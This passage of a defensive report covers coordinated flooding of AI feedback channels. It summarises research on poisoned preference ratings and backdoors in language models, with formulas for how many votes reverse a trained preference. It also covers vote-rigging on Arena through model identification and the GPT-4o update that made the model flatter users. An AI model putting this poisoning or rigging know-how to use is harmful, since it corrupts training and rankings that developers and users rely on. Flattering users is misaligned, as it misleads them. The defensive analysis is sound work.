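# Defending crowdsourced AI feedback and reporting channels against coordinated flooding

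## The channels and the two ways a flood does damage

Companies that build AI systems, and the organisations that monitor them, depend on four kinds of channel to collect judgements and reports from large numbers of outsiders. In preference ratings, paid raters and users mark which of two answers is better, and visitors to public websites vote on which model should rank higher. In bug bounties, security researchers report flaws for a reward. In community flagging, users flag harmful content. Through incident-report portals, witnesses and people who have read the news report accidents in which an AI system played a part.

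Flooding means submitting so many entries to a channel that they distort its results or overwhelm its reviewers. The first harm, capture, is a change in the aggregate result, such as what a model learns to prefer or which model tops a ranking. The second, exhaustion, is the loss of reviewers' time, so that they miss true reports or reach them late. A channel's exposure to each harm depends on what happens to a single submission.

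### Preference ratings

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a rater judged better. Developers use them mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rated higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They then collect preference data and use it to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Finally, the language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rater's click therefore affects the finished model indirectly, by changing the reward model, which scores far more answers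 than the raters saw.

The step from clicks to numbers usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per competitor. If competitor A has the score s_A and competitor B the score s_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Two competitors with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of two about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded wins and losses as probable as possible. With just two competitors, the fitted gap s_A − s_B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. In a reward model, the competitors are answers and the model computes each score from the text, so a rating of one answer also affects the scores of similar answers that nobody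 rated.

The formula has no term for who submitted a comparison, so unless the operator intervenes, a hundred clicks from one person count as much as one click each from a hundred people. A vote against a settled consensus also moves the scores more than a vote that agrees with it. Suppose the current scores give A a 90% chance of being preferred to B. Under the standard training rule, one more vote for A produces an update proportional to 0.1 that widens the gap between the scores, while a vote for B produces an update proportional to 0.9 that narrows it.

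Channels differ widely in who can submit entries. Professional workforces produce most of the preference data for the leading models, usually through specialist vendors. In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the data in the early batches. The receiver pays for every entry, and an outsider has to be hired before submitting any. Vendors also test their raters with gold questions (items with a known answer, mixed in with the rest) and keep a trust score for each person. These checks do not rule out capture. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) changed what image generators produced by planting preference pairs that looked innocent enough to pass such checks. They assumed, but did not test, that an attacker could get access to the rating process.

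Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside a product are open to every user. Clicking one takes a second, and the receiver does almost no work because software counts the clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of such clicks being used to train a model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and one of several changes was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

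The episode shows that thumbs ratings can affect a model's behaviour, although nobody attacked OpenAI and the company could not say how much of the shift came from the thumbs alone. Before launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users. The results looked good, but the measures included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. A developer who trains and tests on the same signal will have trouble noticing that something has distorted it.

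Public voting sites are the most open channels. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and picks one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may vote, as often as they like, but only votes on anonymous models count. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. A vote takes perhaps a minute of reading. Votes feed the public leaderboard, and Arena shares some of the feedback with model developers, as its *How It Works* page explains. Developers also test unreleased models there under codenames, so a distorted vote count could influence which version a company releases. Anonymity gives only partial protection against partisans. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang et al. could tell which model had written a reply more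 than 95% of the time.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws in software and, more recently, unsafe behaviour in AI products. A report first goes to triage, where reviewers decide whether it is valid, how serious it is and who handles it. If it passes, engineers fix the flaw and the sender collects a reward.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, follows this pattern, with two triage teams that can pass reports to each other (OpenAI, 2026). Much of its design restricts what people can send. Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to break its own rules, are out of scope. Reports of planted text hijacking an AI agent count only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule makes senders do some testing, but reviewers must then repeat the attack several times to check the claim. The programme also accepts reports of ways around OpenAI's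 automation controls and account bans, so it pays people to find holes in the company's defences against flooding. Researchers must apply to take part. Anthropic restricted entry further in May 2025, when an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced that its next bounty would be by invitation only, with applications open.

For decades, the labour of writing a plausible report limited how many were sent. Language models have removed most of that labour. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. One of his examples was a report that included a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session, but the session was fake and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl. A report like this, written by AI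 and plausible-looking but with false or unchecked claims, is called an AI slop report.

The work of reviewing a report has not fallen as much as the work of sending one. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four members of a seven-person team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work in total. By early July, about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine. At that confirmed rate (the share of submitted reports that reviewers find to be true and in scope), the team read twenty reports for every real flaw, which took between 30 and 240 hours of work. Several of those people had about three hours a week to give. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

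### Flags and incident reports

Community flagging lets users mark an AI answer, a shared image or a published chatbot as harmful or against the rules. It usually takes a click or two and a choice from a menu. Depending on the operator, a flag may join a queue for a human moderator, who has to open the item, work out its context and compare it with the policy. Or software may count the flags and hide the item once they pass a threshold, before any person has looked at it. Unlike the other channels, flagging can also harm another user, because whoever made the item loses it if a false flag succeeds.

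Incident-report portals collect accounts of harm that happened or nearly happened. The best-known public example, the AI Incident Database, holds more than 1,000 incidents and invites anyone to add to them, so that researchers and developers can avoid repeating old failures. The sender fills in a form and supplies a source. Under the database's editorial guide, a submission must describe a specific event with a real or narrowly avoided harm that probably would not have come about in the same way without the AI. If the event is already on file, the new report is added to the existing record. This rule limits capture, since a hundred reports of one crash should still make one incident, but someone has to match the reports to the incident.

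Other projects build on the database's entries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, sorts the incidents by type of risk and severity and charts the trends, so slanted submissions, if accepted, would slant the charts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that editors cannot avoid some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details. The queue can also fill up without an attack. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of submissions that fell outside the database's criteria because they concerned risks that had not yet harmed anyone.

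Some portals ask senders for more evidence. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, asks for a source that its staff can retrieve, and sets aside whatever they cannot verify instead of counting it. Other schemes restrict who reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes mandatory schemes, in which organisations must report certain incidents to an outside body. Invented senders are much less of a threat to an authority that already knows which organisations it regulates.

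### Capture and exhaustion

An invented case shows how capture works. A company trains a health chatbot on users' comparisons of its answers. For questions about a certain supplement, 1,000 users have compared an answer that recommends it with one that urges caution, and 300 preferred the recommendation. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the recommendation scores 0.85 points below the cautious answer. The seller's friends then submit 600 comparisons, all favouring the recommendation, which now leads by 900 to 700 and scores 0.25 points higher. Most of the original users preferred caution, but the reward model now scores the recommendation higher, so training will push the chatbot towards it. The flood did this without exhausting reviewers' time, and they may not have noticed it.

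As an example of exhaustion, imagine a reporting desk that can read 20 reports a week and normally receives 15. A flood adds 100 false ones each week. The reviewers reject every false report they open, but the backlog still grows by 95 a week. If they read in order of arrival, a true report that comes in at the end of the third week has 285 others ahead of it and will wait more than fourteen weeks. The desk's records stay accurate, but if that report describes a dangerous flaw, the flaw stays open for more than three months.

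Capture generally threatens channels that tally responses, such as thumbs ratings and public votes, while exhaustion threatens channels where reviewers read submissions, such as bounties. Flagging is vulnerable to both when an operator combines an automatic threshold with a human review queue. Reviewers at incident portals read the reports first, but people who later chart the reports count them.

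### Where floods come from

A flood can come from Sybil accounts, which a single party controls and presents as separate people. It can also come from an organised group of real people, such as fans, employees or members of a movement who answer a call. Each of them has a genuine identity and perhaps a sincere opinion, so checking identities will not remove them. Both kinds of flood are coordinated campaigns, in which many submissions follow a common plan.

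Many unconnected people can produce a similar volume without coordinating, because the same reward or new tool has given them the same idea. Limiting entries per account does little here, since each person may send only one or two. The last source is automated agents, which are programs that find a target, write the submission and send it with little human involvement. They overlap with the other sources because one attacker may run a thousand agents, or a thousand unconnected people may run one each, and the receiver often cannot tell which.

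The best-documented bug-bounty floods come mostly from unconnected people following the same incentive. Stenberg suspected that curl's reporters were after the money, which ran from $500 to $10,000 per flaw, but he also thought that many of them believed they were helping. Some got round bans by opening new accounts, a very small-scale Sybil tactic. Money cannot be the whole incentive, because Brockmeier reports that a member of Stenberg's audience had seen a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google paused its programme on 1 October 2026 over a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. This case is less clear, because Google did not describe a common plan behind the submissions or say how far people were involved in sending them.

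These floods are therefore better evidence about exhaustion than about hostile coordination. They show clearly how quickly reports that take little effort to produce use up reviewers' limited time. They are much weaker evidence of what a deliberate opponent would do, since such an opponent could learn the triage rules, vary each report slightly, and time the flood to bury one particular true report.

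A defender who does not yet know which source to expect can still work in a sensible order. The first step is to estimate how many entries would change the result or fill the reviewers' week, and what it would take to send them. The next is to limit what each submitter can contribute, which doesn't require anyone to judge who is honest. The defender can then weight the remaining entries by each submitter's past reliability and search them for signs of coordination. The queue of entries that get through has to be managed so that reviewers still find true reports when volume is high. Deciding whether to narrow or close the channel is best left until last, since a closed channel turns away true reports along with false ones.

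## How many poisoned ratings it takes to change a trained model

A poisoned rating is one that someone submits to push a trained model towards a behaviour they have chosen. Published experiments have changed models with between a hundred and several thousand poisoned ratings. Much of that variation comes from what the attacker could control and how much honest data covered the same subject, so a developer can learn more by counting their own data than from any single published figure.

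### Counting the votes on one topic

Suppose a developer holds 100,000 preference pairs, and 200 of them concern whether patients can safely stop taking a certain medicine without seeing a doctor. Raters preferred a cautious answer in 120 of these pairs and a permissive one in the other 80. Somebody then adds 41 votes for the permissive answer, which now leads 121 to 120. The added votes make up 0.04% of the whole dataset but 17% of the votes on this topic. The local share matters more, since the other 99,800 pairs contain no votes on the question.

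The same sum works for any topic. If M votes favour the leading answer and m favour its rival, the number of added votes that gives the rival a share q of the new total is

k = qM/(1 − q) − m

In the example, 40 added votes produce a tie and 41 give the permissive answer a bare majority. At 121 to 120, a Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers almost equal scores, so training would hardly push the model either way, and the honest raters' preference would be lost. Reversing the original result, with 60% for the permissive answer, takes 100 added votes. A 75% share takes 280, and 90% takes 1,000, only about 1% of the dataset. A few hundred added votes would therefore train the model toward the permissive answer. Someone who can change existing votes needs fewer, because each change subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other. Changing 21 votes turns 120–80 into 99–101.

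This is only a first estimate, because votes on similar answers to related questions also affect the model. If thousands of other pairs reward caution about medicines, they will support the cautious answer here, and an attacker will need more than k votes. A topic unlike anything else in the data has no such support. To use the estimate, a developer can sort the dataset into topics, calculate k for each one where a reversal would do harm, and compare it with the number of entries one person could send in a day.

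Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of damage. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) flipped labels only on pairs about hate speech. Flipping all of these labels lowered the accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7% to 59.1%, and of another from 66.7% to 63.4%. Flipping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by about two points and one point, respectively. The attacker was the training platform, which could alter any label, so the figures show how visible the damage is, not what a group of raters could achieve.

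### Experiments up to 2024

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users organised to make it post racist messages. This was an early case of a hostile crowd steering a chatbot, but the users sent Tay text rather than rating its answers, so the case provides no estimate of how many poisoned ratings an attack needs.

Rando and Tramèr (2023) later studied poisoned ratings in RLHF in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Their attacker was a rater who wrote some of the prompts and marked the more harmful of two answers as better. With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger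 was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

Getting the backdoor into the finished chat model was much harder and took about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs. Less was enough when training made more passes over the data or the attack covered a single harmful subject. In the last stage of RLHF, the attacker can no longer choose or mislabel anything.

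The attacker in *Best-of-Venom*, by Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), could also write the answers, not just label them. The attacker wanted a model to speak well or badly of a named company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, without any trigger. After the attacker enlarged one public dataset by about 5% with poisoned data, the reward model scored the planted answer above the human-preferred one in 88% of comparisons, up from 22%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8%. One round of training against this reward model doubled the frequency of the wanted statements in most experiments.

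RankPoison, an attack that Wang and colleagues presented in *RLHFPoison*, required changing only the preference labels. According to Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, the attacker flipped selected preferences to favor longer answers, and the trained model wrote noticeably longer answers without behaving much worse in other ways.

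*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models across eight scenarios and found that larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. The size of the effect had a log-linear relationship with the poisoned share, meaning the results fall on a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The effect also spread to triggers that the poisoned data did not include, so a developer who finds and deletes one trigger cannot assume the problem is gone.

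### Experiments since 2025

Most of this early work assumed an attacker inside the data-collection process, but the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. This user asks questions that sometimes make the model give a false answer, and clicks thumbs up whenever it does. The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained them mainly with KTO, a method that learns directly from thumbs ratings of single answers.

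In one test, an attacker tried to make the model accept invented financial news. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model picked the false statement in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. They suggest that the clean ratings pushed the model in unrelated directions, so they did little to cancel the poisoned ones. The attacker supplied about 1% of the data but probably almost all of the feedback on the invented news, leaving few honest ratings to outvote it.

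Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it was, because the model only has to choose the false statement, not produce it. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented news or an invented animal, datasets of up to 5,000 ratings had no effect, even with 40% of them poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. But after only 200 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 2,000, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks.

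*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between the answers a model chooses and the answers it writes. Its experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models became more likely to express a negative view of AI when the subject came up. However, the preference they had learned carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

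Other experiments, including *Best-of-Venom*, found that the later stages of training strengthen the poison's effect. Duan and colleagues found the same with image generators. Their attacker submitted pairs of images and left the labelling to honest raters. When these pairs made up 2% of the data, the reward model preferred images with the attacker's chosen feature in 88% to 100% of comparisons, and repeated rounds of training then amplified the preference. Duan and colleagues note that for this to work, the image generator must already produce the feature occasionally, since a reward cannot reinforce something that never appears.

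That condition explains much of the disagreement. A model asked for a picture of fruit will sometimes draw strawberries, and a model asked for code will sometimes take an insecure shortcut, so biased ratings can reward those outputs. They have few chances to reward unprompted facts about an animal that does not exist, or harmful instructions from a model with safety training, because models seldom produce either. Developers should therefore worry most about bad behavior that their model already shows in a mild form.

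It also matters a lot which labels are flipped. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They used the internal workings of an earlier reward model to find the pairs that taught safety most strongly, then flipped their labels. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, or about 510, cut the safety score by eight to nine points, while flipping ten times as many at random barely changed it. An outside rater could not select pairs this precisely, and the researchers did not use these reward models to train a language model. Still, the result means that a test with random errors will badly underestimate the damage from a deliberate attack.

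The table sets the main budgets side by side. No model in it comes close to the size of today's leading systems.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Models | Poisoned items | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 7 and 13 billion parameters | 212 pairs (0.5%) | Reward model's accuracy falls from 75% to 44% with the trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 7 and 13 billion | About 5% of pairs | Backdoor reaches the finished model |
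| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers and labels | Reward model of about 3 billion | 3,500 pairs (1%) | Planted answer wins 90% of comparisons, up from 65% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers and labels | Reward model of about 3 billion | 2,000 pairs (4.6%) | Planted answer wins 88%, up from 22% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and thumbs | 7 billion | 100 ratings among 10,000 clean ones | False option chosen 73% of the time, up from 34% |
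| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and thumbs | 7 billion | 5,000 ratings (50%) | False claim in 16% of open answers |
| Shi and colleagues | Which labels to flip | Reward models of 1 and 3 billion | About 510 labels (0.5%) | Safety score falls by 8 to 9 points |
| Duan and colleagues | Images, with honest labels | Image reward models | About 900 pairs (2%) | Chosen feature wins 88–100% of comparisons |

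### What the theory adds

Theoretical work asks what the cheapest possible attack would cost. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who knows everything about the training process, can invent any pair, and wants the finished model to match a particular target. They simplify the models so that scores depend on a weighted sum of features. For DPO, the attacker must add at least roughly

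n ≥ (λ/0.28)(d − √ε)² − N

pairs. Here d is the distance between the target model and the starting model, ε is how closely the attacker needs to match the target, λ is the strength of a penalty that holds training near the starting model, and N is the number of existing pairs. The first term grows with the square of the distance, so an attacker who wants a target twice as far away faces a first term about four times as large. When N is larger than the first term, though, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. That limits its use to a developer with a large dataset.

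For RLHF, the paper gives upper limits on what the best attack would need, which grow in proportion to N. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. This result alone should not decide which method to use, because their analysis assumes that the second stage of RLHF finds the best possible model for the poisoned reward, and Rando and Tramèr found that much of the poison did not get through that stage. There are also few experiments on DPO. When Hillel and colleagues repeated their invented-animal test with DPO, they reported figures of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but the multiple-choice figure with KTO was between 51% and 65%.

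Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, turn from adding pairs to flipping the labels of existing ones. Training adjusts a model along a gradient, the direction and strength of the pull that the data exert on it, and stops when the pulls cancel out. In the simplified version of DPO that they study, flipping a label changes the total pull by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in. For training to stop at the attacker's target, the flips have to cancel the pull g that the clean data exert there. Each flip can contribute at most 2β, where β is a setting that controls how sharply DPO responds to preferences, so the attacker needs at least

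(|g| − ε)/(2β)

flips, where ε is now the amount of pull that the attacker can leave uncancelled. If β is 0.1 and g has length 10, an attacker who needs an exact match must flip at least 50 labels. The true number may be higher, and sometimes no set of flips will work, because the attacker can use only the pairs that happen to be in the dataset.

The limits in the theory grow with the size of the dataset, but in the experiment the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. Both results can hold if the clean data in the theory oppose the attacker's target and the clean data in the experiment mostly concern other things. Gathering another 100,000 ratings on unrelated subjects would do little to protect the medicine topic, but another 200 honest ratings on that topic, split in the same way, would raise the number of poisoned ratings needed for a bare majority from 41 to 81.

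### Why 250 documents do not imply 250 ratings

The best-known evidence that a small, fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text collected largely from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

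The pattern also held in supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example answers. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

There are good reasons not to apply this number to ratings. The attacker in these experiments writes the exact text that the model learns to produce, while a rater can only approve or reject existing text. The trigger phrase also appears in no honest document, so nothing in the clean data contradicts it, whereas honest people have usually voted on the questions that a campaign would care about. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that real models go through, and further training on clean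 text slowly weakened one of theirs. For ratings too, though, a growing dataset will not protect a subject on which it contains no honest data.

### From the laboratory to a working pipeline

How far these budgets apply to a given channel depends first on whether the attacker can write the answers. Hillel and colleagues tested this with 200 poisoned items in a dataset of 2,000. An attacker who could insert answers into the training data got the false claim into 93% of the model's open answers. With the same budget, a user who could only prompt and rate had no measurable effect on open answers about the invented animal.

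Who chooses the questions matters just as much. In an open channel, one user can spend an afternoon asking about the medicine 41 times and rating every reply. A paid rater who receives pairs at random will see the topic in only one pair out of 500. To change 21 of the 120 cautious votes, an attacker would have to control about 17.5% of the workforce, because those raters would receive, on average, the same share of the 120 pairs.

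Developers rarely train on everything they collect, and what they discard affects how many poisoned ratings an attack needs. Removing exact copies stops only careless attackers, since Hillel and colleagues found that varying the wording of the prompts did not weaken the attack and may have helped it slightly. Training on a random tenth of the ratings reduces a hundred poisoned ones to about ten, but it reduces the honest ratings on the topic in the same proportion, and an attacker can respond by sending ten times as many. Limiting what each account can contribute and weighting ratings by each rater's reliability are more useful because they change the ratio of poisoned to honest ratings.

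Ratings can change a model only if they are used in training. Some developers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to find faults or compare versions, and outsiders usually cannot tell which developers also train on them. OpenAI trained the flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 partly on these ratings. The users were rating honestly, and their ratings could amplify flattery because chat models already tend to flatter.

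However, the episode doesn't show how many poisoned ratings an attacker would need, because the clicks came from a very large number of people with a mild preference for agreeable answers. A small group trying to change the model's general manner would have to compete with all of those clicks, but it would compete with far fewer on a subject that few people ask about.

### Defences in the data

Poisoned preferences can be hard to filter out because they can look very much like honest ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues found detection ineffective, since their planted answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. Shi and colleagues report better results from a filter that removes the pairs contributing least to safety. Removing 4% of the data raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one, while random removal changed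 either score by less than a point. Removing more gave smaller gains. However, they tested the filter on ordinary data with ordinary mistakes, so the results do not show how much of a deliberate attack it would catch.

Separating the stages of training has more direct support. Baumgärtner and colleagues weakened their attack by using different data for the reward model and the language model. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the prompts used to train the reward model would be reused in the final stage, so using new prompts there removes one of their attack's conditions. They also suggest having one person write a prompt and another rank the answers, but they did not test this.

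Robust losses are training rules that expect some of the labels to be wrong. Nika and colleagues point to versions of RLHF and DPO that other researchers proposed in 2024 to cope with corrupted data. One common approach assumes that a fraction e of the labels flipped at random. If a share p of the recorded votes favours an answer, the corrected share is

(p − e)/(1 − 2e)

With e at 10%, the formula raises a recorded majority of 60% to 62.5%, which corrects for random mistakes. After the attack on the medicine topic, the permissive answer has 50.2% of the votes, and the correction raises this to 50.3%. As long as e is below one half, the formula never moves a share across the 50% line, so a loss of this kind can correct for careless rating but cannot restore a majority that a campaign has reversed.

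An ensemble trains several reward models on different parts of the data and combines their scores, for example by taking the median. If the developer divides the votes at random, every model receives about the same mixture of honest and poisoned votes, and the ensemble adds little protection. Dividing them by account works better. Suppose the developer splits the medicine topic into five equal groups, each with 24 cautious votes and 16 permissive ones. If all 41 poisoned votes come from one account, they land in a single group, and the other four still have cautious majorities. If they come from 41 accounts, each group receives about eight and ends up close to a tie. The attacker therefore needs many accounts, not just many votes. However, an attacker who knew how the developer assigned accounts to groups could reverse three of the five with nine votes each, or 27 in all, which is fewer than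 the original 41, so the assignment should be random and secret.

These calculations count votes, and a neural network may respond differently, so developers should test their own pipelines. They can copy the dataset, add k poisoned pairs on a sensitive topic, train a small reward model and see whether its rankings on that topic change. The test needs a separate set of questions on each sensitive topic, with answers from people the developer trusts, because in nearly all of these experiments the targeted behaviour changed while general scores held steady. If the rankings change, collecting more trusted ratings on that topic is a cheap remedy. In the medicine example, a hundred unanimous trusted ratings would raise the number of poisoned votes needed for a bare majority from 41 to 141.

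## How many votes it takes to move a public model ranking

A public leaderboard calculates scores directly from votes, with no training in between, so the number of votes needed to change a ranking is easier to work out than the number of poisoned ratings needed to change a model. Researchers have done most of this work on Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. Simulations on its past votes suggest that a few hundred well-placed votes can move some models up a place. Casting those votes is harder than simulating them, because the site chooses which models each visitor sees.

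### The arithmetic of a rating

Arena publishes its Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a model that leads another by g points should win a share of

1/(1 + 10^(−g/400))

of their battles, as the site calls its head-to-head comparisons. A lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate, and a lead of 10 points means only 51.4%.

Take a model that has won 5,000 of its 10,000 battles against equally rated opponents. If the opponents' ratings stay fixed, 296 extra wins bring it to 51.4% and raise its rating by ten points. More generally, raising a model with W wins by g points takes about

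k = W(10^(g/400) − 1)

extra wins. To push a model down, an attacker adds losses instead, and W becomes the number of losses. The table gives k for a model that has won half its battles.

| Points gained | After 1,000 battles | After 10,000 battles | After 100,000 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 58 | 579 |
| 5 | 15 | 146 | 1,460 |
| 10 | 30 | 296 | 2,963 |
| 20 | 61 | 610 | 6,101 |

New models are the easiest to move. Under Arena's rules, updated on 30 April 2026, a model can join the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, and at that point 30 extra wins are worth ten points. But the 95% margin of error after 1,000 battles is about 22 points either way, so a ten-point push would be hard to tell from luck. After 10,000 battles, the margin is about 7 points.

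An attacker also has to wait for the target model to appear. If it appears in 1% of battles, an attacker who votes only in those needs about 30,000 battles to cast 300 votes, which takes about 83 hours at ten seconds per battle. The wait is shorter for some targets because Arena shows the best models more often, and its rules allow it to do the same for new models. Arena reweights the votes to correct for uneven sampling, which should cancel part of this advantage.

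### Recognising the hidden model

Battles are anonymous, so an attacker has to recognise the target model from its answer. Huang et al., whose team included Arena's three founders, studied how hard this is in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025. Asking a model who it is often works, but the site discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. The researchers therefore sent the same prompts to 22 models, collected 50 answers per model to each prompt, and trained a simple classifier on the words in them.

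With the best prompts, the classifier recognised most target models with more than 95% accuracy. Mathematics, coding and non-English prompts worked especially well. Collecting the answers cost at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

These tests used equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models. The target rarely appears on the site, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce several stray votes for every correct one. The stray votes would hardly slow the attack, because random votes in other battles made little difference in the simulations, but they would give a defender more activity to examine.

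Huang et al. added simulated votes to 1.67 million past ones to estimate the effect on rankings. The simulated attacker voted for the target model when they recognised it and otherwise abstained. Huang et al. put the number of votes needed to change the leaderboard at roughly a thousand, but it varied widely.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Battles viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd (pushed down) | 557 | 35,000 |
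| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The fifth-placed model needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but another 2,045 to reach third, because the gaps between neighbouring models are uneven. The model in 129th place was easy to move partly because it had only 2,443 votes, against 47,703 for the one in fifth. An attacker who recognised models with only 90% accuracy could still move it from 129th to 79th with 1,383 votes.

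### Voting in other models' battles

Another ICML 2025 paper, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues), describes an attack that avoids most of the waiting for the target model to appear in a battle. It works because each model's Bradley–Terry score depends on the others. Suppose the target ranks just below a rival. When the rival meets a third model, a vote for the third model lowers the rival's score, and the target may overtake it without taking part. The attacker tries to recognise both models in every battle and picks the result that most helps the target.

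The researchers simulated this on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. When attackers knew the models' names, 20,000 rigged votes raised six models by about ten places on average, compared with about four places when they rigged only the target's own battles. With 5,000 votes, the target rose five places, compared with at most one when only its own battles were rigged. Even when the target never appeared, 20,000 votes raised it five or six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

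Min and colleagues write that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a ranking. That is plausible for a gain of one place where scores are close, but the smallest budget in their detailed results is 5,000 votes. Their six models started at around 92nd place on average. Among 22 other models, the average gain was only about two places, and the fourth-place model did not move.

Min et al. count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, while Huang et al. count only those in which the attacker votes for or against the target. Min et al.'s 5,000 votes should therefore be compared with the number of battles viewed in the table above, where every change took at least 10,000.

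In a more realistic simulation, the attacker had to identify 25 models from their answers, using a classifier that was right about 79% of the time on new prompts. An attacker with the full voting history raised four target models by about five places on average, while an attacker with only the public ratings raised them by about three.

Neither team cast rigged votes on the live site. Min and colleagues collected answers there from three models, and their classifier recognised between 22 and 30 of the 30 answers from each. This suggests that an attacker could recognise models on the live site, but there is no live evidence on whether rigged votes would count or how soon the operator would notice them.

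### Larger leaderboards and honest votes

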